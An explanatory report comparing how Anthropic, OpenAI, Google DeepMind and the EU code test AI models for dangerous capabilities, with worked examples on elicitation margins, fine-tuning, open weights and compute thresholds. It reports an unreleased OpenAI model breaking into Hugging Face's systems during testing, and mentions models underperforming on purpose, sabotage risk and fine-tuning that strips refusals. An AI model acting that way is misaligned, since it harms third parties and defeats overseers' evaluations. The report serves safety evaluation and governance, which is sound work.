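Three companies' policies and one European code show how developers test for dangerous abilities. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI still used it to classify a new model in September 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework several times, and the table describes the February 2025 version. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

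| | What developers test | Safety margin | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All publicly released models and the riskiest internal ones, with no set standard for elicitation | No figure | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | A version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and in the best available scaffolds, plus fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | No figure, but OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound | A new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a change such as offering fine-tuning or releasing weights |
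| Google DeepMind | The model with suitable scaffolding and other aids | An alert level low enough to give warning before the next round of tests | Regular rounds, or a model with an exceptional jump in ability |
| EU code | The model with as much elicitation as realistic attackers could manage, and with the tools its users will have | Required, with no figure | Six months passing for a company's most capable models, or a material change from post-training, tools or computing power per task |

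OpenAI makes the clearest link between tuning and access. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune a model, OpenAI fine-tunes it before testing. It is less strict about models it fine-tunes or distils itself. If the original model was below OpenAI's "High" level, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This presumption is sensible when the original was already heavily tuned, but risky when it had little tuning for the dangerous task.

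Anthropic's policy addresses fine-tuning mainly through security. For models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced groups could cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. The policy does not require a separate analysis when someone finds a better scaffold or tuning method for a model that is already public. Anthropic could leave that analysis until its next Risk Report, which may be six months away.

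The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite in February 2026, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

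None of the four documents gives a margin that an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, for a version of its framework from before the 2026 rewrite. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The grades cover written commitments, so a company could be doing better or worse in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on a web forum, similarly criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

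Vague wording has legal consequences too. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to accuse a company of breaching a margin it never stated. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

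### From fixed margins to judgement

Some earlier frameworks included specific numbers. Anthropic's first policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) or three months of post-training improvements. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

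In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It had found that the short interval led teams to test often rather than well, and it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise buffer. In its review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

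Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, partly because capability was then rising fairly smoothly with scale. That judgment may have been right for the models of 2024, but the assumption of smooth growth is less reliable now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) notes that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" and lists this as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

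Missing elicitation could also have used up a sixfold buffer in effective compute, leaving no room for the larger models the buffer was supposed to allow for. If a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold increase adds 10 × log₁₀ 6, or 7.8 points. AISI estimates that good elicitation can be worth five to twenty times the training compute, which would add 7 to 13 points.

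Developers now rely more on judgement, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic acted before they were certain that a model had reached a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

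During testing that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as its models approach or reach the critical thresholds.

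### Two models with the same score

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and two hypothetical models, Hazel and Rowan, both score 50% as released. Hazel has already been heavily tuned for this kind of work, and the best further preparation a likely attacker could manage would add 3 points. Rowan has had almost no such tuning, and the same effort would add 15 points. An attacker could bring Hazel to 53% and Rowan to 65%, so the developer should treat only Rowan as over the threshold.

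A simple rule covers both cases. Treat a model as over the line if

S + G + M ≥ T

S is the measured score, G the gain the evaluator expects from an attacker's further preparation, M an allowance for error in G, and T the threshold. This rule is an inference from the evidence on elicitation. None of the four frameworks contains it, although the EU code requires a margin for later improvements and incomplete elicitation.

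The size of M depends on how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose the error in G follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then there is about a 4% chance that an attacker could get Hazel to 60%, and about an 89% chance for Rowan. A developer that accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model needs an M of 6.6 points, which puts Hazel at 59.6, just under the threshold. If the developer accepts a 1% risk, M is 9.3 points, and both Hazel and Rowan are over the threshold. For an ability that could be used to kill many people, 1% seems easier to defend than 5%.

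A fixed margin on the released score cannot separate the two models. With a 5-point margin, the developer would clear both, and with 10 it would flag both. Flagging Hazel without good reason could use up compute and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power for running the models), and the company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

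Still, an advantage of a fixed margin is that nobody has to estimate G. Developers know far more than outsiders about how much tuning a model has had, and they have a commercial reason to describe it as fully tuned. A fair compromise would be to assume a large gain for every model unless the developer can show that learning curves level off under several good methods. The experiments with password-locked models showed that one flat curve isn't enough.

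### Open weights and access through a service

What an attacker can add also depends on how they get the model, since people who use it through its developer's service can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that. Suppose that prompts and scaffolds account for 1 of Hazel's 3 extra points and 4 of Rowan's 15, and fine-tuning for the rest:

| Form of access | Hazel's highest score | Rowan's highest score |
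|---|---|---|
| Developer's service, without fine-tuning | 51% | 54% |
| Developer's service, with unrestricted fine-tuning | 53% | 65% |
| Open weights | 53% | 65% |

Before any allowance for error, Rowan is below the threshold as an ordinary service and above it with open weights. The developer might reasonably offer the service but should not release the weights or allow unrestricted fine-tuning. It could perhaps offer limited fine-tuning by screening customers' training data, but it would have to test whether attackers could evade the screening. This fits OpenAI's approach of adjusting elicitation to the expected access, and its rule that enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights calls for a new assessment.

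Rowan's 65% still matters if the developer keeps the weights private, because someone could steal and fine-tune them. Rowan therefore exceeds the threshold for security decisions. A model can need the stronger protection against theft without needing the stronger restrictions on ordinary use, a difference that a single label of "dangerous" or "safe" would hide.

Later improvements in methods matter more for open weights, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer that hosts a model on its own service can retest it next year, add safeguards or withdraw it. If better methods added 2 points a year, Hazel would go from 53% to 61% in four years. The margin for open weights has to last for as long as anyone would still want to misuse the model, rather than only until the next test, as it does for a hosted model. That period may end when a more capable open model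 overtakes Hazel, because Hazel would then add little to what attackers could already do.

### What a rule based on training compute misses

Some laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to identify which models need attention. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

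The EU also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

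Most fine-tuning would fall far short of that. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵, but fine-tuning that takes 1% of the original compute needs only 3 × 10²³. Even a large criminal budget might not be enough. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the limit. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that the attacker had at least a million dollars. Someone could therefore add all of Rowan's 15 points without meeting the Commission's indicative criterion. Companies that put a downloaded model through very large-scale reinforcement learning might exceed it.

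The rule is more reasonable as a way to divide up paperwork. Giving every hospital or small firm that fine-tunes a model the duties of a frontier developer would be excessive. But if most modifiers are exempt, someone else has to consider what their modifications could do, and the original provider is the obvious candidate. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage.

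Training compute can also understate a model's abilities before anyone other than its developer modifies it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses 1% more compute to tune it, with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The recorded total is 4.04 × 10²⁴, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but on the tuned tasks the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. The AI Act partly allows for such cases, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

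Scaffolds and longer reasoning do not add to training compute, but both greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A user can get a more capable system without further training by paying for more reasoning, or by running many attempts and checking the results automatically.

Unlike a test score, a model's training compute is roughly known to the developer before training starts, and the model cannot lower it by performing badly on purpose. Compute rules are therefore still useful for deciding which developers must run thorough evaluations, but falling below a compute threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe, particularly if it has had little tuning so far.

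### The case for ignoring the source

There is a good argument that thresholds should ignore where a capability comes from. Harm depends on what the whole system does, and an attack that takes down a power network does the same damage even if two thirds of the attacker's success came from the scaffold. The contributions of pretraining, tuning and scaffolds are also often impossible to separate, because they interact. A rule that depended on separating them would let each developer blame the danger on someone else's fine-tuning or tools.

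Developers largely define their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI classified Astra, it described what the model could do with the right tools and access. One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. That test applies regardless of how the models acquired the ability.

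For Hazel and Rowan, the result depends on what "the whole system" means. If it means the system as the developer released it, both models score 50% and pass, which is the wrong result for Rowan. Adding the developer's own scaffold might not help, since both would still pass if it raised their scores to 55%. But if it means the best system a likely attacker could build before the next test, Hazel reaches 53% and Rowan 65%, and only Rowan exceeds the threshold.

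With that second meaning, the argument is right about where to put the threshold, which is 60% for both models. Their tuning histories matter only as evidence of how far an attacker could raise their scores, and direct measurement is better evidence. If evaluators fine-tuned Rowan with several good methods and a realistic budget, and it never scored above 52%, they should accept that result, however little tuning it had before.

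Often, though, evaluators can't measure a capability directly. Outside evaluators may be unable to fine-tune a closed model, and nobody can test a method that does not exist yet. They then have to predict, and knowing where a capability came from helps them do that. For example, Anthropic's other test for automated AI research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or compute, could plausibly be responsible for much of it, and if progress therefore seems likely to speed up further.

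### What the source changes in practice

Once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, the source of the capability matters when its developer decides how to respond, even to people who think the threshold should ignore it. The table lists what each source usually implies. These are inferences from the experiments on tuning and scaffolds, and they don't appear in this form in any framework.

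| Main source of the dangerous ability | Cost for others to reproduce it | Can the developer remove it? | Will the next model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | High without the weights | Only by pretraining again on different data, or imperfectly by later training | Probably, and to a greater degree |
| Tuning | Low for anyone with a similar base model and suitable data or an automatic checker | Yes, by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but others can put it back | Only if the developer repeats the tuning |
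| Scaffold or longer reasoning | Low, and often close to zero once someone publishes the method | Only on the developer's own service | Usually available at once, but the gain may be smaller or larger |

Guarding a model's weights is most useful when its dangerous abilities are hard to reproduce. If Rowan's dangerous ability comes from pretraining, guarding its weights denies attackers something they could not easily make. If the ability comes from brief fine-tuning on public data, attackers could do the same to any comparable open model, so guarding Rowan's weights achieves much less. In that case, evaluators should try the same fine-tuning on the best open models, and authorities may need to prepare defences that don't depend on keeping the ability scarce.

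An ability that others can reproduce cheaply could also weaken developers' own rules. OpenAI's rules let it reduce its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must both approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. If such an argument rests on an open model that is dangerous only after tuning, the developer should account for the cost and skill that tuning requires, because these still stop some attackers.

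Removing a dangerous capability is harder than the table may suggest, because fine-tuning can restore it. If a developer finds that tuning on security exercises pushed Rowan over the threshold and releases the earlier checkpoint instead, the released score falls back to 50%. But an attacker with the weights and similar exercises can return it to 65%. Releasing the earlier checkpoint removes most of the risk only if the model is offered through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning. Training the model to refuse has the same weakness, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

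If the ability comes from pretraining, the developer should expect it in every later model trained on similar data, and can start on safeguards before the next one exists. Developers have more choice about an ability that comes from tuning, but they want models that program well and are unlikely to give up tuning for it, even though programming draws on many of the same skills as finding security flaws. A scaffold's effect on the next model is harder to predict, because stronger models have gained less from scaffolds than weaker ones on some kinds of work and more on others.

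Developers can look for the main source of a rise in dangerous capability by testing the checkpoints from before and after tuning, each with and without the scaffold. The four results show whether one change accounts for most of the rise or whether the danger appears only when tuning and scaffold are combined. If it appears only in combination, blocking either one may be enough to prevent it for as long as the block holds.

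### When to test again

A calendar is a poor guide on its own, because a new method can raise a model's score the week after a test. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding may call for new safeguards even if the model itself has not changed. Existing policies cover several of the events that should lead to a new test:

| Event | Response | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly more capable model | Full assessment | Anthropic and OpenAI |
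| Fine-tuning or open weights for an existing model | New tests that include fine-tuning | OpenAI |
| A material change from post-training, tools or computing power per task | Updated assessment | The EU code |
| None of these for six months | Updated assessment anyway | Anthropic and the EU code |
| A new method that uses up half of a model's remaining margin | New tests of every model near the line | Nobody yet; this is an inference |

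For the last event, evaluators could keep a few reference models, some heavily tuned and some not, and try each promising new scaffold or training method on them. Hazel's best expected score is 7 points below the threshold. If a new method added more than 3.5 points to a similar reference model's score, evaluators would retest Hazel before the six months ended. Including untuned reference models is important because a method that greatly improves them may do nothing for a model that has already had similar training.

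Developers also need to test during training, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI's framework allows for this if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Testing the raw checkpoint can miss the danger, because the score after tuning can keep rising while the base score stays flat, as in *No Second Run*. A developer could therefore tune a copy of each checkpoint on dangerous skills in a secure environment, using a short, fixed procedure, and compare the copy's score with the threshold.
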